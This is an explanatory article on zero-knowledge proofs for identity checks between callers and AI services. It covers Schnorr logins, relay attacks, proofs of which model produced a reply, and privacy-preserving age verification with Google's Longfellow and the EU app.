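# Zero-knowledge proofs for identity checks between people and AI services: what they can prove

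## What a zero-knowledge proof says, and the two checks at issue

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic procedure that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. A person can use one to show that they know a key without sending it, and a company can use one to show that a calculation produced a certain result without disclosing the data behind it. The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. Researchers now apply it to two checks between people and artificial intelligence (AI) services. The service checks who is calling, and the caller checks which model is answering.

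AI services have reason to check who is using them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, such users also go through resellers that obscure information about them, and through a grey market of proxies.

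Callers cannot easily check which model a provider is running either. A provider can save money by sending requests to a smaller model when traffic is heavy, or by reusing an old answer to a similar question. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that callers cannot detect this from the visible text alone if it happens rarely. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three "shadow" services, which resell access to well-known models, and reports signs of deceptive model claims at some of the endpoints tested. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a 2025 audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models because their outputs did not follow the expected distribution. This is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems, because providers put their own hidden instructions before the user's text, and *AgentProv* warns that this alone can make an honest provider fail a text-based test.

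### Prover, verifier and three properties

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, treated a proof as a conversation between a prover, who makes the proof, and a verifier, who checks it. They compared an ordinary written proof to one in a book, and their own kind to one a lecturer explains in class, where listeners can interrupt with questions. The verifier picks its questions at random and tolerates a tiny chance of error.

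Such a conversation has to meet two conditions. Completeness means that if the statement is true and both parties follow the procedure, the verifier almost certainly accepts. Soundness means that if the statement is false, no strategy gives a prover more than a negligible chance of getting it accepted. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover, only the randomness of its own coin tosses.

Their first example uses arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number m. With m = 7, the squares are 1, 2 and 4 (3² is 9, which leaves 2), while 3, 5 and 6 are not squares. When m is very large and its factors are secret, nobody knows an efficient way to tell squares from non-squares. Suppose a prover who can tell them apart claims that x is a non-square. The verifier picks a random number r, secretly flips a coin, and sends r² for heads or x·r² for tails. The prover must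 then say whether the coin landed heads or tails.

If x is a non-square, so is x·r², so the prover can tell it from the square r² and is right every time. With m = 7, x = 3 and r = 2, heads gives 4, which is a square, and tails gives 5, which is not. If the prover is lying and x is a square, say 2, then heads gives 4 and tails gives 1. Both are squares, so the prover can only guess. The probability that a lying prover guesses correctly in all of 20 rounds is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.

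The third property, zero knowledge, requires a definition of learning nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues' test was whether the verifier could have written the whole conversation alone. They compared the verifier to a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter can already invent the same conversation that the officer would provide, the call is pointless. An honest verifier in the coin game learns nothing from the replies, because it knows each toss before the prover names it. But a dishonest verifier could send a number of its own choosing and find out from the reply whether that number is a square. The definition therefore requires that every verifier, honest or not, could have simulated the conversation, and the 1985 paper gives a longer protocol that meets this requirement. The journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*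 (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), defines zero-knowledge proofs as those that convey "no additional knowledge other than the correctness of the proposition in question".

In practical uses, the public claim is called the statement, and the secret data that makes it true is called the witness. Early zero-knowledge proofs covered only problems in number theory. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption exists, every statement in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP is the class of statements for which a computer can check a proposed witness in reasonable time. A login qualifies because anyone who saw the secret key could check it against the public one, and a run of a language model qualifies because anyone who had the model could run it again.

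### From a conversation to one message

A conversation is awkward for an AI service, which would have to stay available for questions from every customer who doubted a reply. The remedy came out of work on smart cards. In 1986 Fiat and Shamir, in *How To Prove Yourself*, described a card that proves its owner's identity without giving the card reader anything a forger could reuse. A trusted centre publishes a number n, the product of two secret primes. The card holds a secret number s, and the matching public number v satisfies s²·v = 1, again keeping only remainders after division by n. Working out s from v is infeasible for anyone who cannot factor n. With a single secret number, one round goes as follows:

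1. The prover picks a random r and sends z = r².
2. The verifier sends a random bit e, either 0 or 1.
3. The prover sends y, which is r if e = 0 and r·s if e = 1.
4. The verifier checks that y² = z when e = 0, or that y²·v = z when e = 1.

A forger who guesses the bit in advance can prepare a z that works for that bit, and so passes half the time. Nobody without s can prepare for both bits, because anyone who had both answers, r and r·s, could divide r·s by r to get s. The protocol therefore shows that the prover has s, not just that a suitable s exists. Cryptographers call this stronger guarantee knowledge soundness. The secret stays safe because r masks it and changes in every round.

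The verifier's bits carry no information and matter only because the prover cannot predict them. Fiat and Shamir replaced them with the output of a public function f. Designers today use a hash function for f, which turns any input into a short, random-looking string. The prover chooses the z values for all the rounds, feeds them into f together with the message it wants to sign, and reads the question bits off the result. It has to settle on the z values first, since changing any of them changes the questions. Anyone can later recompute f and check the answers. This method, called the Fiat-Shamir transform, replaces the exchange between prover and verifier with a single message from the prover.

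At a card reader, a forger has to try each guess in front of the verifier, and Fiat and Shamir thought odds of 2⁻²⁰ were enough to deter people from showing a forged passport. With the transform, the forger can try new z values in private until they get questions they can answer, so Fiat and Shamir raised the security level to at least 2⁻⁷². Song's recent design for AI services also allows for repeated guessing. It assumes up to 2⁶⁴ queries to the hash function over the life of the service, and still requires the total chance of accepting a reply that breaks its rules to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰.

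Fiat and Shamir pointed out that a signature sent as a single message cannot be zero-knowledge in the original sense. If everybody can recognise a valid signature and nobody can forge one, the verifier could not have written it alone. Later definitions get around this by modelling the hash function as an ideal random function and letting the imaginary simulator choose the function's outputs, which no real party can do. The secret remains protected, but the recipient can now pass the message on and convince other people with it.

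### Commitments and zkSNARKs

Proofs about large amounts of data also need a commitment, which is a short fingerprint that fixes the data without revealing it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how commitments are used with model weights. Once the prover has published the fingerprint, it cannot change the data, but it can "open" the commitment at chosen positions to show that the values there match the fingerprint.

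A common construction is the Merkle tree. The prover cuts the data into pieces, hashes each piece, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To open one piece out of a million, the prover reveals it along with about 20 neighbouring hashes, and the verifier recomputes the path to the root. A plain hash commits the prover to the data but does not always hide it. Someone who has the hash of a date of birth can hash every date in the past century and look for a match, so a hiding commitment mixes in a secret random value.

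Commitments and the Fiat-Shamir transform make possible the zkSNARK, short for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) describes a shift towards these proofs in machine learning, because they let the public check that a model ran correctly. "Succinct" means that the proof is short and that checking it takes far less work than repeating the calculation. In one common design, the prover commits to a redundant encoding of its working, in which any error shows up in many places, and the hash function determines which few places the prover opens. "Non-interactive" means that the prover sends a single message. "Argument" means that the proof is sound only against provers with realistic computers, since one with unlimited computing power could find two sets of data with the same fingerprint. This is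 a weaker guarantee than Goldwasser and colleagues required, because theirs had to hold even against unlimited provers.

### How a language model produces a reply

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights are numbers, often billions of them, set by training. It reads and writes tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. To produce one token, the computer turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer mostly multiplies these lists by tables of weights, then applies a few simple nonlinear functions to the results. The intermediate values are called activations. The last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, the computer picks the highest-scoring token. Many services instead pick a token at random, favouring high scores, so the same question can get different replies.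 The computer adds the new token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The text usually begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the provider that the user may never see.

Models normally calculate in floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Proof systems work with exact whole numbers and remainders. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured therefore use quantised models, in which coarser numbers, often small integers, replace the originals. The prover must show that an equation holds for each multiplication, and the witness must include every activation as well as the weights. This is a large part of why proving a reply takes so much more computation than producing it.

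### Two relations

Before anyone can prove anything, somebody has to write down exactly which witnesses count for which statements. Cryptographers call this rule a relation. The two checks between a caller and an AI service have these relations in their simplest form:

| | Key relation | Model relation |
|---|---|---|
| In words | "I know the secret key for this public key" | "There are weights that match this commitment and give this output on this input" |
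| Statement (public) | public key pk | commitment c, input x, output y |
| Witness (secret) | secret key sk | weights W, random value r used in the commitment |
| Condition | PublicKey(sk) = pk | Commit(W, r) = c and Model(W, x) = y |
| Prover | the caller | the AI service |

Fiat and Shamir's card and Schnorr's protocol, a later method based on a different hard problem, both prove versions of the key relation. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic, proves a version of the model relation. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights and sends a proof with each reply (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

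A fingerprint is far shorter than the weights, so an enormous number of different weight sets must share it, even though nobody can find two of them. The caller would therefore learn almost nothing from a proof merely that "there are weights" matching the fingerprint. The model relation is useful only with knowledge soundness, which guarantees that the provider holds matching weights.

A valid proof certifies that "the encoded relation holds", as Xia and colleagues put it, given the security assumptions of the proof system. It establishes nothing beyond that relation, and the key relation doesn't cover who is using the key. One human can hold a thousand keys, a thief can use a stolen one, and a program can use any key it has access to. Each of the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's complaint could have passed this check with a key of its own. Fiat and Shamir's scheme relied on the centre to establish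 identity. The centre had to check each applicant physically before issuing a card, and Fiat and Shamir urged it to double-check what it recorded.

The model relation has similar gaps. It does not name a model, so a reseller could commit to a small, cheap one and produce a valid proof for every reply. The caller therefore has to get c from a source it trusts, such as the developer of the model it wants. The relation also does not include a test of whether y is true or safe. If x covers only the user's question, the relation describes a run without a system prompt, and a service that uses one cannot prove its real replies until someone adds the prompt to the relation.

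The condition Model(W, x) = y makes sense under greedy decoding, where one input gives one output. Under random sampling, the output also depends on random draws. If the relation let the prover choose those draws freely, a provider could look for ones that lead to the reply it wanted, and nearly any reply would pass.

Even a much fuller relation describes a calculation rather than an event. Song's relation includes hidden prompts and the sampling rule, but Song says the resulting claim is about possessing a suitable record of the computation, "not about which GPU executed what" (a GPU is the kind of chip that runs most models). Both simple relations also leave out time. A one-message proof stays valid, so an eavesdropper who copied a caller's proof could present it again. To prevent this, the verifier usually supplies a fresh random number, which becomes part of the statement. Song's statement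 contains one from the client, so an old proof does not fit a new request.

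## Logging in by proving knowledge of a secret key

Logging in was among the first practical uses of zero-knowledge proofs, and it is still the one that requires the least computation. A password must be sent to the service that checks it, and so must an API key, the long code that programs usually send with each request to an AI service. Anyone who intercepts one can reuse it. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because the secret never leaves the caller.

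Feige, Fiat and Shamir (1988) formally defined knowledge soundness in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Identity*. A prover counts as knowing a secret if someone who could rewind the prover and rerun it with different questions could work out the secret from its answers. Their login scheme ran about a hundred times faster than schemes based on RSA, then the best-known public-key method.

### Schnorr's protocol in small numbers

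In Fiat and Shamir's basic scheme, the verifier asks one-bit questions, so the scheme needs many rounds. Schnorr's scheme, from *Efficient Identification and Signatures for Smart Cards* (1990), needs only one round because the verifier picks its question from a very large range. The security of Schnorr's scheme depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find x given a number g and the remainder of gˣ after division by a large prime.

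A toy version keeps remainders after division by 23 and uses g = 2. The powers of 2 are then 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat. Since the cycle has 11 steps, only an exponent's remainder after division by 11 matters. The caller's secret key is x = 7, and the public key is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13. A login goes as follows:

1. The caller picks a random number to use once, called a nonce. Here it is 3, and the caller sends 2³ = 8.
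2. The service sends a random challenge, here 4.
3. The caller multiplies the challenge by the secret and adds the nonce. This gives 3 + 4·7 = 31, which leaves 9 after division by 11, and the caller sends 9.
4. The service checks that 2⁹ equals 8·13⁴. On the left, 512 leaves 6. On the right, 13⁴ leaves 18, and 8·18 = 144 also leaves 6, so the service accepts.

The two sides agree because 13 is 2⁷, which makes the right-hand side 2 to the power 3 + 4·7. The service can check this using only public numbers. (Published versions put a minus sign in different places, which does not affect the security.)

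With numbers this small, anyone could find the 7 by trying all 11 exponents. The internet specification *Schnorr Non-interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof* (Hao, 2017) gives typical sizes of 2,048 to 3,072 bits for the prime and 224 to 256 bits for the length of the cycle. Many current systems do the same arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve, which keeps the numbers shorter.

A caller without the secret fails because anyone able to answer two different challenges after the same first message could compute the key. Suppose the caller reuses the nonce 3 and the service sends the challenge 5. The response is 3 + 5·7 = 38, which leaves 5 when divided by 11. An observer who has both responses can compute 5 − 9 = −4, which is the same as 7 when counting in elevens. The challenges differ by 1, so the secret is 7. In general, the secret is the difference between the responses divided by the difference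 between the challenges.

A prover who cannot compute the secret key can prepare for only one challenge and hope that the service picks it. The chance of that is 1 in 11 in this example and 1 in 2⁷² with the challenge length that Schnorr used for signatures. Schnorr proved that any program that succeeds appreciably more often could be turned into one that finds the secret key.

The same subtraction can expose an honest caller's secret key. Hao warns that if a faulty random number generator repeats a nonce, anyone who sees the two logins can compute the key. Knowing the difference between two nonces is also enough, as when a badly designed device adds 1 to the nonce each time.

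Zero knowledge requires that somebody without the secret could have written the conversation. They can do this by choosing the challenge and response first, say 6 and 2, and then finding a first message that fits. The check requires 2² to equal the first message times 13⁶, keeping only remainders after division by 23. Since 13⁶ leaves 6, the first message has to be 16, because 16·6 = 96 leaves 4. The conversation 16, 6, 2 passes the check, though it was made without the secret key, 7. A forger can't do this in a live login, where the first message has to be sent before the challenge arrives.

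This argument assumes that the service picks its challenges at random. Schnorr acknowledged that the protocol is not zero-knowledge if the challenge can depend on the first message. A dishonest service could hash the first message together with a document of its choice and send the result as the challenge. Schnorr's signature scheme derives its challenges in the same way, so the caller's response would complete a valid signature on a document the caller had never seen. *About Machine-Readable Travel Documents*, a paper on electronic passports, describes such "challenge semantics" attacks as threats to privacy. A passport reader could, for example, hash the place and date into its challenge and keep the answer as evidence that the passport had been there. One remedy is to make the service commit to its challenge before it sees the first message.

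### Relayed logins

So far only the caller has proved knowledge of a secret key. The service can do the same with its own key. But even if both proofs are correct, the two parties may not be talking directly to each other.

*Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*, by Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio, illustrates the problem with a customer who pays at a restaurant using an identity card that runs a zero-knowledge protocol. The restaurant's owner is a criminal with a secret radio link to an accomplice, who is choosing a diamond at a jeweller's. When the jeweller's equipment sends a challenge, the accomplice relays it to the owner, who passes it to the customer's card. The card's answer returns by the same route, and the jeweller concludes that the accomplice is the customer. The criminals only forward genuine messages and never learn the secret key.

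Desmedt and colleagues named this the mafia fraud after a remark by Shamir in the *New York Times*. Shamir had said he could visit a Mafia-owned store a million times and its owners still could not impersonate him. Zero knowledge only guarantees that they could not do so after he left, and they could still impersonate him during the visit.

The online equivalent is a website that imitates an AI service's login page. When a customer logs in, the site opens its own connection to the real service and forwards every challenge and response. This gives the site an open session in the customer's name, which it can use to read old conversations or spend the customer's credit. Requiring the service to prove its identity too does not prevent this. Bengio, Brassard and colleagues pointed out in *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems* (1991) that the middleman can forward both sets of messages.

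Their solution was to put the card inside a closed metal box that blocks radio signals while it answers. A later approach, distance bounding, measures how long each answer takes. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a card that answers a microsecond late could be up to 150 metres further away than it seems. Distance bounding suits doors and shop tills, where the honest card should be within reach, but it is of little use to an AI service, whose honest customers may be on another continent.

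Online services can use channel binding instead, which ties each proof to one encrypted connection. Web connections use a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS), in which the two ends agree on fresh secret keys. Whited (2022), in *Channel Bindings for TLS 1.3*, specifies how each end derives a 32-byte value from those keys. The value is unique to the connection, and disclosing it does no harm. Both sides can then prove their keys as follows:

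1. The caller opens a connection, and each end computes the channel value for itself.
2. The service makes a one-message Schnorr proof of its own key. It gets the challenge by hashing its first message together with its public key, its name and the channel value.
3. The caller checks this against its own copy of the channel value and a public key that it already trusts. It then sends a proof of its own key, made in the same way but with the caller's name.
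4. The service checks the caller's proof against its own copy of the channel value.

The service proves its identity first so that the caller does not reveal its own to an impostor. Hao's specification has fields in the hash for the prover's name and for context such as the channel value. Including the name allows a party to reject its own proof if an attacker sends it back.

A fake site now has two connections, one to the customer and one to the real service, each with a different channel value. The customer's proof contains the first value and the service checks the proof against the second, so the hashes differ and the check fails. The fake site cannot correct the proof without the customer's secret key.

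This works only if the two connections never share a value. In older versions of TLS, an attacker in the middle could sometimes make the values match through a flaw called the triple handshake. TLS 1.3 always produces unique keys, according to Whited. The value identifies the connection, not the login inside it, so Whited also forbids using it for more than one login protocol on the same connection.

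Channel binding cannot help when the key's owner takes part in the fraud. Bengio and colleagues called one version of this the terrorist fraud, in which a traveller at a border passes the officer's questions to a friend abroad, who willingly answers them with the friend's own card. The resellers that trouble AI companies have an easier task, because a reseller can log in with its own key over its own connection and then pass on requests from a thousand customers.

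### Passkeys and certificates

Most people who use this kind of proof today use a passkey, which replaces a password with a pair of keys. Passkeys rely on *Web Authentication* (2026), a standard whose third version the web standards body W3C completed in August 2026. A phone, security key or password manager creates a separate pair for each service and gives the service only the public key. At login, the service sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with the secret key, usually after asking for a fingerprint, face or PIN.

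The signature also covers the web address of the page that asked for it, so a fake site at a different address cannot get a signature that the real service will accept. Even without channel binding, this blocks the usual relay attack, but it relies on the browser and on the system that assigns web addresses. If an attacker obtained a fraudulent certificate for the real address and intercepted the traffic, the address would match. A signature that also covered the channel value would expose the attack.

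Services prove their identity with TLS certificates. A certificate authority that the browser trusts signs a certificate stating that a public key belongs to a domain name. When a browser connects, the server uses the matching secret key to sign a hash of the messages exchanged so far. Those messages include fresh random values from the browser, so an old signature can't be reused. When someone opens an AI service in a browser and signs in with a passkey, the person and the service have each proved that they hold a secret key.

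According to Hao, making an elliptic-curve Schnorr proof takes one multiplication of a curve point by a large number, and checking it takes about the same amount of work. An ordinary laptop does this in well under a millisecond, and the signatures that passkeys and certificates use take about as long. The steps a person takes to sign in are far slower. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025) reports figures from nine companies that belong to the alliance, an industry group that promotes passkeys. Signing in took 8.5 seconds on average with a passkey and 31.2 seconds with other methods, such as codes sent by text message or email. Of the attempts with passkeys, 93% succeeded, compared with 63% for the others. The companies did not assign customers to one method or the other at random, so some of the gap may come from who chooses passkeys, but touching a sensor is still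 very likely quicker than typing in a code from an email.

Passkeys are now common. They accounted for 26% of all sign-ins at the companies in the index, and the FIDO Alliance (2026) estimates that 5 billion are in use worldwide.

### What zero knowledge adds

Passkeys and certificates use ordinary digital signatures, which already avoid revealing the secret key. Fiat and Shamir regarded login proofs and signatures as interchangeable when the aim is to stop a forger immediately and nobody will later show the record to a judge. Replacing the passkey with a Schnorr proof would gain very little for an everyday login to an AI service.

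A service that keeps the signature from a login can later prove to others that the holder of a key answered a particular challenge. The record of an interactive zero-knowledge login is not evidence, because the service could have made it up, just as anyone could make up 16, 6, 2. A person who asks a chatbot about an illness or a political cause might prefer this kind of login because it leaves no signed trace. The one-message proofs in the mutual login above lack this advantage, since anyone can check them.

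Zero-knowledge proofs can also prove statements that a plain signature can't. Someone who signs in with a passkey has to identify one public key, so the service recognises the same account each time, although two services can't match their records by comparing keys because each has a different one. Feige and colleagues extended Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's general result to proofs with knowledge soundness. A caller could therefore prove "I hold the secret key for one of these thousand public keys", which would let a service admit a paying subscriber without learning which one.

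### A key identifies its holder

Neither Schnorr's protocol nor a passkey proves who is using the key. Bengio and colleagues quote the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons's observation that such a system "is identifying the key rather than the individual". Some password managers let users share passkeys. The fingerprint check does not prove who is calling either, because it takes place on the caller's device. The service normally receives only a confirmation that the check succeeded, and a program that imitates such a device can produce the same confirmation with no person present. To establish whether a human is calling, a service needs evidence from outside the login, such as a record from an issuer that has met the person.

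The caller learns equally little about the service. A valid certificate shows that the connection ends at a server authorised to use a certain domain name. In a large service, that server usually passes the request to other machines, and the certificate doesn't show what they run. If the provider replaced its model with a cheaper one between two messages, the browser would still accept the certificate and the encrypted connection would continue.

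## Proving one's age from a government credential

A service that needs to know whether a user is an adult has to rely on someone who has checked, usually a government. Many governments now issue credentials, which are signed records such as a digital driving licence on a phone. Showing a website the whole licence reveals the user's name, address and date of birth, when the website only needs to know whether the user is an adult. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the user is an adult without revealing anything else on the licence.

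Google's Longfellow is a code library that makes such proofs from existing digital IDs. Google published the code in July 2025. *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance* (Stapelberg, 2025) presents the release as part of a partnership with the German savings bank group Sparkasse to support age checks in the EU. The European Commission has since chosen Longfellow for its age-verification app.

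### What the phone proves

Both projects use a common format for digital IDs called the mdoc. The issuer hashes each entry, such as the name, the birth date or "over 18: true", together with a secret random value called a salt. It puts the hashes in a list, adds an expiry date and a public key whose matching private key stays in the phone's security chip, and signs the list. To show only an age without a zero-knowledge proof, the phone sends the signed list, the "over 18" entry and that entry's salt. The website checks the signature and recomputes one hash. It can't read the other entries, but it receives the signature, which is unique to that credential and so works like a serial number.

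With a zero-knowledge proof, the signed list never leaves the phone. The statement contains the issuer's public key, the question, the date and a fresh random number from the website. The phone proves that it has:

1. a list with a valid signature from the issuer that has not expired,
2. an entry "over 18: true" whose salted hash is in that list,
3. a signature on the website's random number, made with the secret key that belongs to the public key in the list.

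If a credential contained only a birth date, the second condition would be that the date is at least 18 years ago. The EU credential doesn't require this comparison because it contains no birth date, only the statement that the holder is over 18.

The third condition ties the credential to one phone. *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2024) calls large-scale copying the most critical obstacle to anonymous credentials. An issuer can recognise and revoke an ordinary credential that many people are using, but anonymous credentials look alike in use, so the issuer cannot tell which one was copied. A copy on a second phone is useless if the key cannot leave the first phone's chip. The device's signature and public key remain part of the witness, because revealing either one would identify the phone.

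### Why ordinary signatures were hard to handle

Most issuers sign credentials with ECDSA (the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm), as do the security chips in phones. Other signatures, such as BBS+, suit anonymous credentials much better, but issuers and phone makers would have to replace hardware to use them. Frigo and shelat concluded from informal inquiries that issuers were unwilling or unable to do so.

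Earlier systems checked standard signatures inside general-purpose zkSNARKs, but they were far too slow. A 2015 system needed 54 to 108 seconds to prove an age, and a 2016 system needed 61 to 160 seconds for a full presentation. Both also required a trusted setup, in which somebody generates shared parameters and must destroy the secrets used to make them. Every issuer, user and website would have had to trust the same setup.

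The slowness came largely from a mismatch between two kinds of arithmetic. ECDSA credentials typically use a curve called P-256, whose points have coordinates that are remainders after division by a particular 256-bit prime. Proof systems also use remainders, but they work best with primes that allow the number theoretic transform, a fast method for producing their redundant encoding. The transform repeatedly splits its task in half, and each split uses one step of a chain of remainders in which each number is the square of the one before and the last is 1. The prime 17 allows four splits, using the chain 3, 9, 13, 16, 1. The longest chain for 23, the prime in the Schnorr example, is 22, 1, which allows only one split.

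P-256's prime has the same defect as 23. Designers therefore simulated its arithmetic using a prime without this defect, which multiplied the number of operations by 40 to 100. Frigo and shelat kept P-256's prime and moved only the transform into a larger number system, formed by adding a square root of −1, much as complex numbers extend the real numbers. The longest chain in this larger system has 97 steps, more than any proof needs. A transform takes about four times as much computation as it would with a prime that lacked the defect.

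A method called sumcheck also reduces the amount of data that needs encoding. It lets a prover convince a verifier that a long sum is correct without the verifier adding it up. For example, with the formula g(a, b) = 1 + 2a + 3ab, the prover claims that the four values of g where a and b are each 0 or 1 (1, 1, 3 and 6) add up to 11.

1. The prover adds up over b alone and sends the result, 2 + 7a. The verifier checks that a = 0 and a = 1 give 2 + 9 = 11.
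2. The verifier picks a random a, say 5. The formula 2 + 7a gives 37, so g(5, 0) and g(5, 1) should add up to 37.
3. The prover sends g(5, b), which is 11 + 15b. The verifier checks that b = 0 and b = 1 give 11 + 26 = 37.
4. The verifier picks a random b, say 4, and computes g(5, 4) from the original formula. It gets 71, and so does 11 + 15·4.

A prover who claimed 12 would have to send a wrong line at some point. Two different lines cross at most once, so checking the line at a random one of about 2²⁵⁶ numbers will almost certainly expose the lie. A sum with 20 variables has about a million terms but takes only 20 rounds to check.

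Frigo and shelat write the entire credential check as a circuit, a layered network of additions and multiplications, and use sumcheck to verify it layer by layer. Sumcheck messages would leak information about the credential, so the phone only commits to them and uses a second proof system, Ligero, to show that the hidden messages would have passed. Ligero needs the encoding that takes a lot of computation, but here it has to encode only the secret inputs and a short record, not every intermediate value. The Fiat-Shamir transform turns the exchange into one message.

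The hash function SHA-256 works on individual bits, and proofs about it run almost ten times faster in a number system built from bits than in one built on a large prime. Longfellow therefore splits the proof into two halves, one for the hash and one for the signature. A dishonest prover could use a hash from one ID in the signature half and a hash from another ID in the hash half. To prevent this, each half computes a random checksum of the hash it uses, and the verifier rejects the proof if the checksums differ.

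### Proof size and speed

Proving one ECDSA signature takes 60 milliseconds, and a proof for a full mdoc takes about 1.2 seconds on a phone, depending on the size of the credential. *Longfellow*, a reference page on proof systems for digital identity, reports 1.17 seconds to make the proof and 0.68 seconds to check it on a Pixel 6 Pro, a phone from 2021, with a proof size of about 300 kilobytes. *Privacy-preserving digital identity*, a later talk by Shelat, puts the time for presenting a credential below 700 milliseconds. Signing in takes several seconds anyway, so few people would notice the difference.

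Some zkSNARK proofs are only a few hundred bytes long, but they need a trusted setup. Longfellow's designers accepted larger proofs and slower checking because a website has far more computing power than a phone. Strictly speaking, Longfellow is not a zkSNARK because of this slower checking. In *ZK Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2025), the designers aimed for about a megabyte of code and data and less than half a gigabyte of memory.

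Crescent, a rival scheme from Microsoft researchers, prepares most of its proof in advance, once per credential. According to *Crescent Longfellow showdown* (2025), this preparation takes 140 seconds and 1.1 gigabytes for a mobile driving licence, measured on a workstation rather than a phone. Better phones alone may not make Longfellow much faster. Ashwin Khan, a developer at the Dutch identity wallet Yivi, tested the library on a phone and found that extra processor cores do not help.

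### Unlinkability

An age check can hide a person's name and still allow tracking. If a phone shows the same signed list to a dating site and a chatbot, the two companies can compare signatures and discover that they share a user. An issuer that sees the signature can also identify the user, because it knows whose list it signed.

Unlinkability, as Frigo and shelat define it, means that websites that pool their records cannot tell whether two visits came from the same person, and that an issuer working with a website cannot tell which person made a visit. *Anonymous credentials* (2026), an illustrated primer, describes the user as hiding among everyone who has obtained a credential.

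A zero-knowledge proof cannot contain anything that distinguishes one adult with a valid credential from another, because a simulator could have produced a convincing proof from the public statement alone. The phone also uses fresh random values each time, so two proofs from the same credential have no recognisable part in common. The statement itself is still visible, so if it names an issuer with only 50 customers, anyone who sees it can narrow the user down to those 50 people.

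The usual alternative is to give the phone a batch of credentials and use each one once. The EU app receives 30 at a time, each valid for up to three months. Websites then see a different signature on every visit, so they can't use it to link visits. But the issuer can still keep copies of all 30 and compare them with a website's records. *libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026) quotes the EU's framework for digital wallets, which says that only zero-knowledge proofs can remove this risk for credentials built on salted hashes.

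### Where the two systems stand

As of late 2026, the specification for the EU's age verification app requires zero-knowledge proofs, but most real checks in the pilots probably still use plain single-use credentials. The Commission added the proofs to its design in October 2025 and called the app technically ready in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission’s white label age verification app* reported that month that the proofs were ready to activate on Android but still missing on iPhones.

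Yivi's *If the European Age Verification app launches today, it will be broken* examined the app's published code. It found that zero-knowledge proofs were switched on only in a demonstration build of the Android app, and that the official verifier had no code to check them. Yivi competes with the EU app, but the code is public, so anyone could have refuted the finding if it were wrong.

Since August 2026, the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* has made a zero-knowledge proof the mandatory way to present an age. The Commission's *App installation* guide offers a test website that accepts the proofs. France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland are piloting the app this year, and the Commission has recommended that every member state roll out age verification by the end of the year. Websites must still accept the plain credential as a fallback from phones that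 cannot make the proof, so a user's protection against the issuer depends on which phone they own.

Google seems further along. The European Commission's *ANNEX B* reports that Google has built Longfellow into Google Wallet and that the dating app Bumble will use it. *Google Wallet ID passes will be available in select EU states this summer* (Campbell, June 2026) also reports a new age check developed with a European bank.

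### What a deployment can still give away

The proof doesn't hide the other data sent with it. A website still receives the visitor's network address and cookies, and can record when they arrived. An AI service that has a customer's email address and card number can identify that customer, no matter how little the age check reveals.

With the plain fallback, privacy also depends on what the issuer logs. The European Commission's *Threat Model*, published in August 2026, tells issuers not to keep fingerprints of the credentials they hand out and tells websites to delete what they receive. It admits that an issuer could secretly keep the fingerprints anyway, and relies on audits and data protection law to prevent this.

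Device checks can also reveal data about users. Before issuing a credential, the issuer has to confirm that the request comes from a genuine copy of the app, for example through Google's Play Integrity service or Apple's App Attest. Yivi warns that Google would learn when someone used the app and could link this to a Google account, and that people whose Android phones lack Google's services would be shut out. A contributor to the project's public discussion page also objected in *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*. The revised design runs this check when the phone obtains its credentials, so Google's records of the check should not show which websites a person visited.

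Other weaknesses can let someone prove a false age. In the version Yivi examined, the phone read the passport, compared the owner's face with the photograph and then sent the issuer the date of birth. A modified app could have sent any date, received a genuine credential and used it to make valid proofs. The Commission now says that this method does not reach the required level of assurance and that countries must replace it. Yivi's remedy is for the issuer to check the passport's digital signature, but the issuer then sees the name and document number, at least briefly.

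A willing adult can also pass the check for a child. By default, the app confirms that the phone is near the browser, so an adult in another city cannot scan a code on the child's screen. But nothing prevents an adult in the same room from scanning it, or from setting up the app on the child's phone. The European Commission relies on small batches of credentials and their three-month expiry to keep this from becoming a business. However, the single-use rule applies to plain credentials. A phone that makes zero-knowledge proofs could reuse one credential any number of times without any website detecting it. The added privacy therefore weakens one of the limits on lending, unless the designers add a nullifier, a code that reveals repeated use without revealing the user.

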